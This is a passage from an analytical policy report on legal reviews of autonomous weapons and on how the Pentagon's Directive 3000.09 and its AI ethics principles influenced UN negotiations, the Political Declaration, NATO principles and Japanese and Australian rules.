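Few weapons are unlawful in every circumstance, so reviews have much of their practical effect through the conditions they attach. If tests show that the armed vehicle can tell combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed in a storm, the reviewer could approve it with a checklist telling commanders when they may use it. In the Netherlands, very few weapons had passed without conditions by 2017, and the conditions bind the whole armed forces. An American lawyer acting alone generally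 cannot impose conditions, but can recommend training or rules of engagement.

The reviewers' authority also varied considerably among the countries that Boulanin and Verbruggen described:

| Country | First year of the procedure | Who conducts the review | Effect of the result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1974 | An independent delegation of legal, technical, medical and military experts | Advisory, and the agency that asked for the review can appeal to the government |
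| United States | 1974 | Authorised lawyers, mostly within the military services | A legal opinion, which Pentagon policy requires |
| Netherlands | 1978 | A working group and a commission chaired by the Chief of Defence | The minister makes a binding decision on their advice |
| United Kingdom | 1998 | Military lawyers from the army, navy and air force | Formal written legal advice |
| Belgium | 2002 | A six-member defence ministry commission, including a doctor | Advisory, but usually followed |
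| Germany | 2015, replacing an earlier format | A steering group led by the ministry's legal staff | Binding unless overruled |

### More than 170 parties, fewer than 20 known reviewers

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews. Those countries include the United States and Israel, which are not parties, so at most 17 parties, or about one in ten, are known to conduct reviews. Most parties therefore seem not to have set up a procedure for the reviews they agreed to conduct when they joined.

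The count is old and probably incomplete. Buchan took it from a 2019 article in The Strategist, *Keeping up with conflict*, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI has given the same maximum for states with a formal review mechanism. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons* mentions only "a few countries". A state could also comply without a formal mechanism, because Article 36 allows a single official to review weapons when the need arises, and some governments may do this without telling anyone. But the true number would have to be several times higher for even half the parties to be complying.

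Many of the other countries buy their weapons abroad and might assume that the seller's government has already reviewed them. The ICRC's *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand, 2006) says the buyer must still make its own assessment, partly because it may have accepted different treaties or plan to use the weapon differently. Britain reviews equipment even if another country's forces already use it. The Netherlands can take a foreign review into account if the other government explains its reasoning or has proved reliable before.

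The United States has reviewed weapons for half a century without accepting the treaty duty to do so, while most states that accepted it have no known procedure. Capacity probably explains part of the difference, since the known reviewers are mostly wealthy countries with large purchasing offices and military lawyers, and the Pentagon has more of both than anyone. Article 36 also provides for no inspectors, so a government can ignore it with little consequence, but the treaty did prompt at least five of the nine procedures in the SIPRI compendium. A treaty requiring something like senior review might likewise gain many signatures but add only a modest number of working review offices.

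### What AI changes

Reviewers of an ordinary rifle or missile can leave most questions about targets to the commander. Whether a particular attack is lawful depends on who is nearby and what the attack is likely to achieve, which nobody can know while the weapon is still being tested. With an autonomous weapon, software makes some of the commander's decisions about targets, so reviewers must estimate in advance how well it will distinguish a soldier from a farmer in places where it has never been tested.

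The available tests are not well suited to machine-learning systems. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that aircraft and missiles behave predictably enough for engineers to measure and repeat the results, but that simulations and field trials give only a partial picture of how a machine-learning system might fail. Buchan warns that a system may score well without anyone knowing why, in which case its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Gaps in the training data may show only when the surroundings change. An enemy can also exploit the software's weaknesses, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system mistakes it for a military transport.

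Reviewers can set stricter conditions, such as limiting a system to defence or to stable, predictable surroundings, or requiring direct human control throughout its use. If none of these would make the system lawful, they should reject it. But a condition only helps if someone can tell when it no longer holds, and "surroundings similar to the training data" may be harder to check than "good weather".

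#### Updates after approval

Reviewers also disagree about when an update makes a weapon "new" again. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Under that test, software that defends a country's own networks would need a new review if engineers modified it so that it could pursue attackers into their networks, but an AI-enabled drone would not need one if it were made lighter to save fuel.

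His rule works well when engineers can describe a change in advance, but retraining a model may alter its behaviour in ways that only tests reveal. Someone would then have to test every update to find out whether it was material, which is already a large part of continuous review. The workload could be heavy. Representatives of the US defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI firms measure product timelines in weeks or months, while Sweden's delegation was conducting only two or three reviews a year in 2017. Some suppliers now sell AI as a service and update it continually through the cloud, so a ministry may never receive a finished product to review.

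#### Software that recommends targets

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Buchan uses a common definition of means as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon. He applies it to three systems that Israel used in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, Gospel does the same for buildings and other structures, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Buchan thinks all three need legal review even though people make the final targeting decisions. Navigation software would not, because it doesn't help choose targets.

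American policy is narrower, since it requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems. According to the SIPRI compendium, the US Army's definition of a weapon system includes only components that directly cause injury or damage. A programme at headquarters that ranks buildings for attack would probably fall outside this definition, and most likely outside Directive 3000.09 as well. Pentagon lawyers advise on new methods of warfare where they think it appropriate, so they might still scrutinise such a programme, though no specific rule requires it.

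Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, favour an approach that the Australian legal scholar Damian Copeland proposed. Reviewers would ask which of a system's functions international law regulates, then check whether the system can perform those functions lawfully. This seems better than arguing over whether a programme is a weapon, because a programme that produces a faulty list of targets can lead to unlawful deaths however it is classified. But it would give a small legal staff many more systems to examine.

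### Sharing methods while keeping results secret

Governments have begun to compare how they review new weapons. Fourteen states did so at a forum in 2015, according to the UK Government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). Australia has since convened three expert meetings on autonomous weapons. The first, in Sydney in March 2023, produced a list of 30 elements of possible good practice, according to the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices*. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) records that experts from eight states, including New Zealand and Norway, attended the second in April 2024. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national practice that government experts presented at the third, in Geneva in March 2025.

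These meetings let ministries copy one another, but some participants, including Australia, New Zealand and Norway, already reviewed weapons. The practice would spread further if the meetings led other governments to start. An ICRC regional seminar included governments more likely to be new to the practice. Its participants came from countries including China, Indonesia and Japan, and the ICRC's legal adviser named only Australia and New Zealand as known reviewers in the Asia-Pacific, according to the ICRC's *Australia*.

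Recent proposals would make the shared material more specific. Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers of military AI, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, and to discuss purchasing in international talks on military AI. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* called for a process to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and reporting. Human Rights Watch still wants a ban on some autonomous weapons.

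Critics have good reason to doubt reviews in which a government judges its own weapons in secret. The reviewers usually work for the ministry that wants the weapon, and outsiders rarely see the records. The United States classifies its records, and Belgium limits access to officials who need to know. Buchan accepts that secrecy can lead to uneven standards and to doubts about whether states review weapons rigorously, or at all. Sweden has done more than most states to address this. Its review delegation is independent of the government, and the public can request any of its unclassified documents.

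Defenders of the system reply that reviewers need test results and design details that an enemy could exploit, but that a state can explain its review method without releasing them. Goussac and Liivoja argue that explaining the method builds confidence even when the results stay secret. It would at least let outsiders see whether the reviewers are independent and which systems they must examine. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether the reviewers applied the method properly, or whether they would stop a weapon their minister strongly supported.

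There is some evidence that reviews do more than approve what the armed forces request. The Dutch attach conditions to nearly every weapon, and Belgian reviewers used firing tests to recommend safety distances for non-lethal projectiles. Governments could publish annual totals of approvals, conditions and rejections without revealing how any weapon works. These totals might understate the reviews' effect, because Dutch officials warn applicants early when a refusal is likely, so they can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon.

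## How the directive's language entered diplomatic texts

Governments compare their legal reviews in small meetings of specialists, but they debate rules for autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocols of this 1980 treaty restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a text. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work.

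The Pentagon's vocabulary reached the United Nations before any of these meetings. In a report of April 2013, five months after the directive was issued, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states to suspend work on "lethal autonomous robotics", a pause the Pentagon did not want. His definition matched the directive's central definition, including the words "select and engage", and he noted that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch accepted it.

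### Judgment or control

The directive's standard for human involvement met more resistance than its definition. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews, began promoting "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote that such control would require predictable, reliable and transparent technology, users who have accurate information and a real chance to intervene in time, and somebody who is accountable for the result.

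The United States answered in its August 2018 paper on human-machine interaction, where it presented the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the expert group as the better standard. It argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment if he pressed a button by reflex whenever the machine recommended a strike. It added that automation could carry out a commander's intention more accurately than manual control. It also recommended methods from the directive, such as realistic testing, training, and displays that operators can readily understand.

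The button example is a good one, and it applies equally well to software that recommends targets. But it favours the American standard less than the paper implied. The word "appropriate" would not by itself rule out an operator who acts by reflex. Roff and Moyes's conditions at least give a reviewer something to check.

Supporters of "control" also have a legal argument. In the September 2026 debate, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegation said the term was needed to determine who is legally responsible for an act by an autonomous weapon that would be a war crime if a person committed it. Defenders of "judgment" can reply that the commander who ordered the attack remains responsible, whatever the machine did afterwards. This argument works well if the weapon behaves as the commander expected. If it does something nobody foresaw, it may be hard to prove in court that the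 commander intended or knowingly risked the result.

Russia has also resisted the campaigners' word "control" at times. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes an earlier session at which both governments objected to references to human control. Yet in September 2026 the Russian delegation called human control important for complying with the law of war, provided that each state could choose its "forms and methods". That condition allows a government to accept the word and still decide what it means.

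### From guiding principles to draft articles

The eleven guiding principles that the expert group agreed in 2019 use neither rival phrase. They require states to retain "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of weapons, and they refer to "human-machine interaction", whose quality and extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon. This dependence on context resembles the American argument that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon, but "human-machine interaction" was already on the group's agenda when the United States used it in the title of its paper.

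Other principles cover testing, risk assessment and protection against hacking, as does the directive. The clearest borrowing, however, is from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. One principle repeats that article's duty to review new weapons almost word for word. The United States could accept this principle because it refers only to states' existing obligations.

In March 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed a longer set of principles and good practices. A year later the six governments and Poland rewrote their ideas as draft articles, the form used for treaties, without committing themselves to a treaty. The draft's prohibitions rested on existing law, while its supporting measures, which included tests, training and limits on a weapon's operation, were closer to the directive.

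Some of this survived in the expert group's consensus report of May 2023. Under the report, states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The directive likewise limits an attack's duration and, since 2023, its area. But the ICRC had recommended limits on targets, duration, geographical scope and scale in May 2021. The expert group could have taken its wording from the ICRC, and the Pentagon's drafters could have read the ICRC's recommendation before they added the limit on area to the directive.

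### The Political Declaration

The State Department presented the Political Declaration on 16 February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, including those unrelated to weapons. The United States revised it after consulting other governments and published the final text that November. The declaration addresses most of the directive's main subjects, usually in looser terms.

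| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Political Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Personnel should exercise "appropriate care" |
| Testing | Realistic tests of hardware and software, repeated after relevant changes | Rigorous testing within defined uses and throughout a system's life |
| Senior oversight | Three named officials approve before formal development and again before fielding | Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, with no named posts or stages |
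| Ability to disengage | A weapon that cannot finish its attack as intended must break off or seek instructions | Safeguards against failure, such as disengaging or deactivating a system |
| Training | Operators must have adequate training before fielding | Users and approvers should understand what a system can and cannot do |

These clauses probably draw more on the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 than on the directive. Under those principles, the Pentagon's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last principle requires engineers to build in the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and the February 2023 draft of the declaration repeats those words. The draft also repeats the principles' language on "explicit, well-defined uses", on minimising unintended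 bias, and on auditable data sources and design procedures. So many matching phrases are hard to explain as the result of independent drafting. The directive's 2023 version incorporates the same five principles, so both texts draw partly on another internal Pentagon document.

#### What changed between February and November

The February draft called for "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment". The final text kept "appropriate care" but dropped the rest, so the directive's best-known wording is missing from the American text most likely to spread it abroad. The final text still mentions judgment in its clause on training, which should prepare people to make "context-informed judgments".

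Other clauses became softer. In February, states were to take "effective" steps such as legal reviews to keep their AI within the law. By November the steps only had to be "appropriate". The ability to switch off a misbehaving system went from a design requirement to an example of a suitable safeguard. But the final text also added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and new language encouraging states to consider using AI to protect civilians.

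The largest cut from the February draft was a clause on nuclear weapons. It would have had states maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The wording closely followed the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The final declaration omits the clause, perhaps because its drafters wanted support from many governments that have no nuclear weapons. The language returned almost unchanged in the document from the military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

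#### Who endorsed it

The United States launched the draft alone. More than forty states had endorsed the final text by the end of November 2023, and 58 had done so by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2024 total is close to Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold of one-third of states. But China, Russia and India, all critical states, stayed out.

The declaration's endorsers disagree about whether a treaty should follow. Austria, which has campaigned for a treaty for years, and Türkiye, which opposes one, both endorsed the text, though they may not understand it in the same way.

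Endorsing states held their first plenary meeting in Maryland in March 2024. They set up working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight, with Austria leading the oversight group. These groups matter because the declaration, unlike some arms treaties, has no inspectors or reporting duty. If officials compare how their ministries test and approve systems, the declaration may still spread procedures as well as wording.

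### Summits and votes

The declaration first appeared at a summit in The Hague, where the Netherlands had gathered governments and companies to discuss responsible military AI. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, supported a separate, fairly general "call to action" there. South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, where about sixty governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action.

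Support fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration, and both the United States and China declined. The three summits' texts differ, so the signature counts do not measure support for the same norm. The American refusal matters more than the drop in signatures because the United States had backed both earlier documents.

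The same change appeared at the UN General Assembly. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. It approved another in 2024 by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The United States supported both resolutions. In November 2025 the committee approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, but the United States voted against it, alongside Russia.

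The first of these resolutions asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the second arranged consultations in New York, where states outside the Geneva convention could take part. Neither created rules for weapons. No government has a veto in the Assembly, so it appeals to supporters of a treaty but not to states that prefer consensus. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits.

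### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

In 2023 the parties to the convention gave the expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The formula let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. From 2024 this was a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round.

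By September 2025 the rolling text referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". This phrase combined the rival standards of judgment and control, and kept the American idea that the right level varies with context. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations still disagreed about what the phrase meant. At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

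The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines the weapons and contains restrictions based on the law of war, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. It no longer uses the term "context-appropriate", and the standard is now "control and human judgment".

#### A definition close to the directive's

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, described a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The final version describes a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The wording clearly resembles the directive's definition, but this is weak evidence of direct influence because "select and engage"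 had been in circulation for so long by 2026.

A smaller phrase in the same paragraph, "specific group of targets", is better evidence. Delegations asked the chair to explain it. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, he said it meant a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as "a particular formation". A category of targets from which the weapon itself selects would not count. The 2023 directive makes the same distinction, with almost the same term and the same example of a formation. The chair did not name a source, and another state could have brought the distinction to Geneva. But the distinction is an unusual solution to a narrow drafting problem, which makes independent invention less likely.

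On another point, the group moved away from American policy. The directive classifies a weapon partly by how the military intends to use it. The chair recorded that the group had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. The UN definition depends instead on "what a system is capable of doing". A drone that can choose its own targets might therefore meet the definition even if its owner always has an operator make the final decision.

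The definition could also cover more equipment. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) argues that the change might bring in sensors and analytical software that only feed information to an autonomous weapon. States might then have to review such equipment under Article 36. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old. If Sari is right, the definition would cover some of the targeting software that the directive most likely leaves out.

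The ICRC (2026) had urged states in August to keep the definition, which it considered "workable and principled". The United States was also pleased with it. Their agreement, unusual in this debate, suggests that a shared definition can spread more easily than a shared policy.

#### Words kept and words removed

Governments explained their views on the final report a week later, at a preparatory meeting for the convention's review conference. The transcript is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

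| Wording | Final report | Positions that states took |
|---|---|---|
| "Control and human judgment" | Kept | The United States, Brazil, Peru and Singapore welcomed it |
| "Meaningful" control or judgment | Absent | Cuba regretted its absence |
| Predictability | Removed | Brazil, Cuba and Mexico regretted the loss |
| Reliability | Removed | Brazil and Cuba regretted the loss |
| Traceability | Removed | Brazil, Cuba and Mexico regretted the loss |
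| Ethical considerations | Removed | Cuba and Panama regretted the loss |

Both sides got their preferred term, "judgment" or "control", but the supporters of "control" lost much of what would have defined it. The losses included predictability and reliability, which were among Roff and Moyes's conditions for meaningful human control. Mexico also wanted a clearer definition of judgment and control, and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on how to apply them in practice.

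Türkiye went furthest in limiting the phrase. Before the group adopted the report, its delegate stated for the record that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct human control. He also read each "must" in the report as restating duties that a state already had. No delegation challenged him when the chair invited further comments, though their silence does not amount to agreement. His statement shows that a government might think it had accepted very little by adopting the report.

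Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists further losses from the final text, which no longer refers to design and development and now covers only the law of war instead of all international law. Dropping design is striking because the directive's requirement for human judgment governs how engineers design weapons. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations.

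The Washington Post reconstructed the final day from documents and interviews with three people who knew about the talks. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that the American and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed session. Smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deletions included a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

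The Post also found that several deleted clauses resembled provisions of the Pentagon's own directive. They are even closer to the Pentagon's AI principles, two of which are "traceable" and "reliable". The Pentagon had adopted these words for itself, yet American diplomats helped remove them from an international text. The diplomats may still have agreed with the words. The Pentagon can interpret, waive or rewrite an internal rule, and it would have less freedom if the same rule became part of a treaty. It was also revising the directive that autumn, so the diplomats may not have wanted to commit to the old wording.

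The United States and France both noted that the group had not settled when a modified weapon needs another review. The directive has a rule for this, although a vague one, and the rule was evidently not enough to produce agreement in Geneva.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Support for binding rules had grown. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument at 98 states. On 18 November, the ICRC appealed to states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force", the phrase the expert group had left out.

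Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Suggested changes included replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments".

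The supporters of a treaty then gave up one point after another. On Friday the draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol. The next version dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning, the plan on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three.

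In 2021, the parties' mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a phrase that Stop Killer Robots criticised at the time as ambiguous. Five years later, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status are still undecided. This is some progress, but Russia, the United States or any other party can still prevent the instrument from becoming binding.

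Løvold blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the mandate over the week, though his account of the last night is mostly about Russia. The American position had been less absolute in September, when the US delegation told the preparatory meeting that work on an instrument would need more time, a mandate of several years and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to these weapons. India suggested a similar exchange on the agreed elements and the 2019 principles. Such exchanges could spread testing and review procedures whether or not a treaty follows.

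### Do soft texts lead to a treaty or replace one?

Supporters of soft texts can point out that the Geneva documents have built on each other. India told the preparatory meeting that the 2026 elements "build upon and concretize" the guiding principles of 2019. The elements include an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, which the principles lacked. States that wanted a much stronger report, such as Brazil and Cuba, still called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The Hague Conventions likewise drew on the Brussels declaration of 1874, which governments never ratified.

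Support for a treaty also rose while non-binding texts multiplied. Austria endorsed the Political Declaration in 2023 and was still pressing for a protocol three years later, so a government that signs a non-binding text can still want a binding one. The figures of 42, 76 and 98 states overstate the trend somewhat, because the first is the number of states that signed a joint statement and the last is the number that supported a binding instrument in general.

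Critics worry that soft texts let governments appear active while avoiding obligations. Türkiye's position fits this description. It joined the consensus on the elements while insisting that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. A weak text can also limit later ones. Once 128 parties have accepted a report that omits the words "predictability" and "reliability", opponents can resist both in any later draft by citing the agreed version. These discussions also take time. Panama questioned the value of repeating ten years of discussion and proposed no more than five days of meetings a year if the group received another mandate that did not include negotiations.

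The events of 2026 only partly support the claim that soft texts displaced a treaty. Russia never endorsed the Political Declaration and would very likely have blocked negotiations even if the declaration had not existed, so the consensus rule better explains the failure. The American case is harder to judge because the United States had promoted a non-binding declaration as its preferred approach, then rejected the softer A Coruña text as well. This looks more like a general retreat from international commitments on military AI than a preference for soft law over hard law.

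Treaty supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as the land-mine campaign did in the 1990s. Løvold thinks serious states will now have to do so. South Africa and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums, and Singapore doubted that a binding instrument could be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. The land-mine campaign achieved the Ottawa treaty without the United States, but it had British and French support. In September 2026 France said it was open to a negotiating mandate, while Britain asked only for a new mandate with broad support inside the convention.

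## How allied militaries adopted similar rules

Allied defence ministries could write AI rules for their own forces without waiting for the talks in Geneva. Japan, Australia and Britain have done so, an official committee has advised the French ministry, and NATO has principles for the whole alliance. The Pentagon published its rules first, so they could have influenced all of these texts. Where that influence is visible, it comes mainly from the five AI ethical principles of February 2020 and much less from Directive 3000.09.

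### From the Pentagon's five principles to NATO's six

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* reports that the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended the five principles in October 2019 and that the Pentagon adopted all of them. In October 2021, NATO included six Principles of Responsible Use in its AI strategy. Both sets cover military AI in general, not only weapons.

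| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | AI must comply with national and international law, including human rights law where it applies |
| Responsibility | Staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible | The same phrase, plus "clear human responsibility" |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Proactive steps" to minimise it, including in data sets |
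| Transparency | Staff understand the technology, and its methods, data and design are "auditable" | AI is "appropriately understandable and transparent", but the word "auditable" is missing |
| Reliability | "Explicit, well-defined uses", with testing across the life cycle | "Explicit, well-defined use cases", with testing across the life cycle and certification |
| Control over failures | The ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems | The ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation" |

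Every NATO principle except the one on law has a counterpart in the Pentagon's list. The match in the last row is especially hard to explain as coincidence. Both texts begin with a system's intended functions, then cover detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and end with switching off systems that show unintended behaviour. Two groups of officials could easily both have wanted an off switch, but they are very unlikely to have independently chosen the same phrases in the same order.

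NATO said it had based its principles on "Allied approaches" and that some allies already had their own, but it did not name those allies. The United States had published its principles 20 months earlier and took part in NATO's decision. NATO therefore almost certainly borrowed from the US list, though it never acknowledged doing so.

NATO also changed the Pentagon's rule on disengagement and deactivation from a requirement into an example of what operators might do. The same change later appeared in the final text of the Political Declaration. American diplomats may have taken the softer wording from NATO, or allies may have asked for it again.

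NATO's principles do not include the directive's approval process. They name no approving official, require no decision before formal development or fielding, and do not define an autonomous weapon. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* therefore overstates them when it describes their oversight requirements as similar to the Pentagon's senior review. In its strategy, NATO does promise "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI, but it does not specify who must act on the results.

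The principles could still lead to procedures. NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to help allies apply them (NATO, 2022), and it restated all six principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.

### Grading the national rules

The national rules fall into three grades:

- **Documented borrowing:** the ministry's own text says that it took something specific from an American document.
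- **Probable borrowing:** the texts share distinctive wording and there was a known channel, but the ministry does not acknowledge a debt.
- **Independent convergence:** the texts share only general themes, or the adopter gives different reasons for its rule.

Similar rules are classed as independent convergence partly by default, because nobody can prove that a drafter never read the American text. This classification applies more to particular rules than to whole countries, since a ministry can copy a test from one ally and write its own prohibition.

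| Country | Text | Who decides | Risk tiers | What counts as autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Guideline on research and development, June 2025 | Ministry panels for law and policy, and for technology | High and low | No general definition, but a ban on lethal weapons "completely without human involvement" |
| Australia | Policy settings, March 2026 | An "Accountable Officer" at each stage | None fixed | No definition |
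| Britain | Ministry-wide directive, November 2024 | Officials at a level that depends on the risk, up to ministers | Five, from minor to critical | A system that can choose its own course of action towards a goal |
| France | Advisory opinion, April 2021 | The chain of command, for each mission | None | A lethal weapon that can change its own rules beyond the limits first set |

None of the four copies the Pentagon's two-stage senior review.

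### Japan's borrowed tests

Japan provides the best evidence of borrowing. Its defence minister, Gen Nakatani, announced the new rules on 6 June 2025, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). The full text is the ministry's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025).

Officials first ask whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power. If a drone's AI only predicts when its engine will need repair, the project is low-risk and the office running it assesses the project itself. If the AI helps aim the drone's weapon, a panel that includes legal experts examines the concept before the project begins. The ministry cancels projects that fail this review. Those that pass count as high-risk, and a second panel reviews the technology at several points, such as before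 the project starts and before design approval, testing and operation.

The guideline describes the Pentagon's five principles in its background section and reprints all ten measures of the Political Declaration. An appendix provides stronger evidence that the Pentagon's work influenced the drafters. It explains how project teams can check the technical requirements with the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of guides and mostly open-source software that the Pentagon published. It also states that two of the questions about reliability are based on the Pentagon's testing guidance. One is whether developers use data that simulates operating conditions throughout a project, and the other is whether the AI could make the equipment connected to it less reliable.

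Some of the borrowed tools also seem to serve little purpose for military systems. Two of them check whether a model treats people unfairly based on characteristics such as race and gender. These checks could matter for software that identifies people, but much less for an underwater drone that looks for ships. This resembles the Venezuelan law that kept Mexico's list of tax havens, although Japan offers the tools as examples rather than requiring them.

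#### Where Japan departs from the Pentagon

Japan's first review comes earlier than the Pentagon's. Japan's guideline mainly covers prototypes, while senior review in the United States begins only at formal development. The guideline also covers more weapons with some human control. For example, a drone whose AI tracks a target that an operator has selected would not need senior review in the United States but would probably count as high-risk in Japan.

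Japan's rule is narrower in other respects. It defines AI as machine learning, so it would not cover a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy, which runs on traditional software. It also covers only research and development, so it does not appear to apply to finished weapons that Japan buys abroad.

Japan's ban on lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement has no equivalent in the directive. Japan had already set out this position in a May 2024 paper for the United Nations, so the ban is better classed as its own. The ban may exclude few weapons. Horowitz's hypothetical missile finds its own target, but it still involves people because a commander authorises its use and an operator launches it. Japan would have to decide whether that meets its other condition, an "appropriate level of human judgment", which is almost the same phrase as the directive's.

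The guideline does not name the officials on either panel and leaves the detailed procedures to a later document. The Japan Times reports that objectivity is a concern because ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects. The screening also depends on how much data companies are willing to disclose. Both problems also affect the Pentagon's reviews, and Japan's addition of a ban has not solved them.

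American rules were one of Japan's models. The ministry had also planned to consult Japan's own AI guidelines for business, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The testing questions still count as documented borrowing from the American rules. The borrowing goes beyond wording because the questions are part of a review procedure.

### Australia's mixture of sources

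In November 2021, Devitt and Copeland (2021) wrote that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for defence. More than four years later, the Australian Department of Defence published one, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). The policy covers all AI that the armed forces and the department use, including frontier AI, from research to decommissioning.

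Its main procedural rule requires an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to answer for each system at each stage. If the department buys software that suggests targets, for example, the officer responsible for the purchase must document the software's risks and limits, accept them, and explain them to the officer who takes over when it enters service. The Accountable Officer also chooses the form of human control, from direct supervision to machines working with other machines. If the AI is part of a weapon, staff must seek early advice on whether it needs a legal review.

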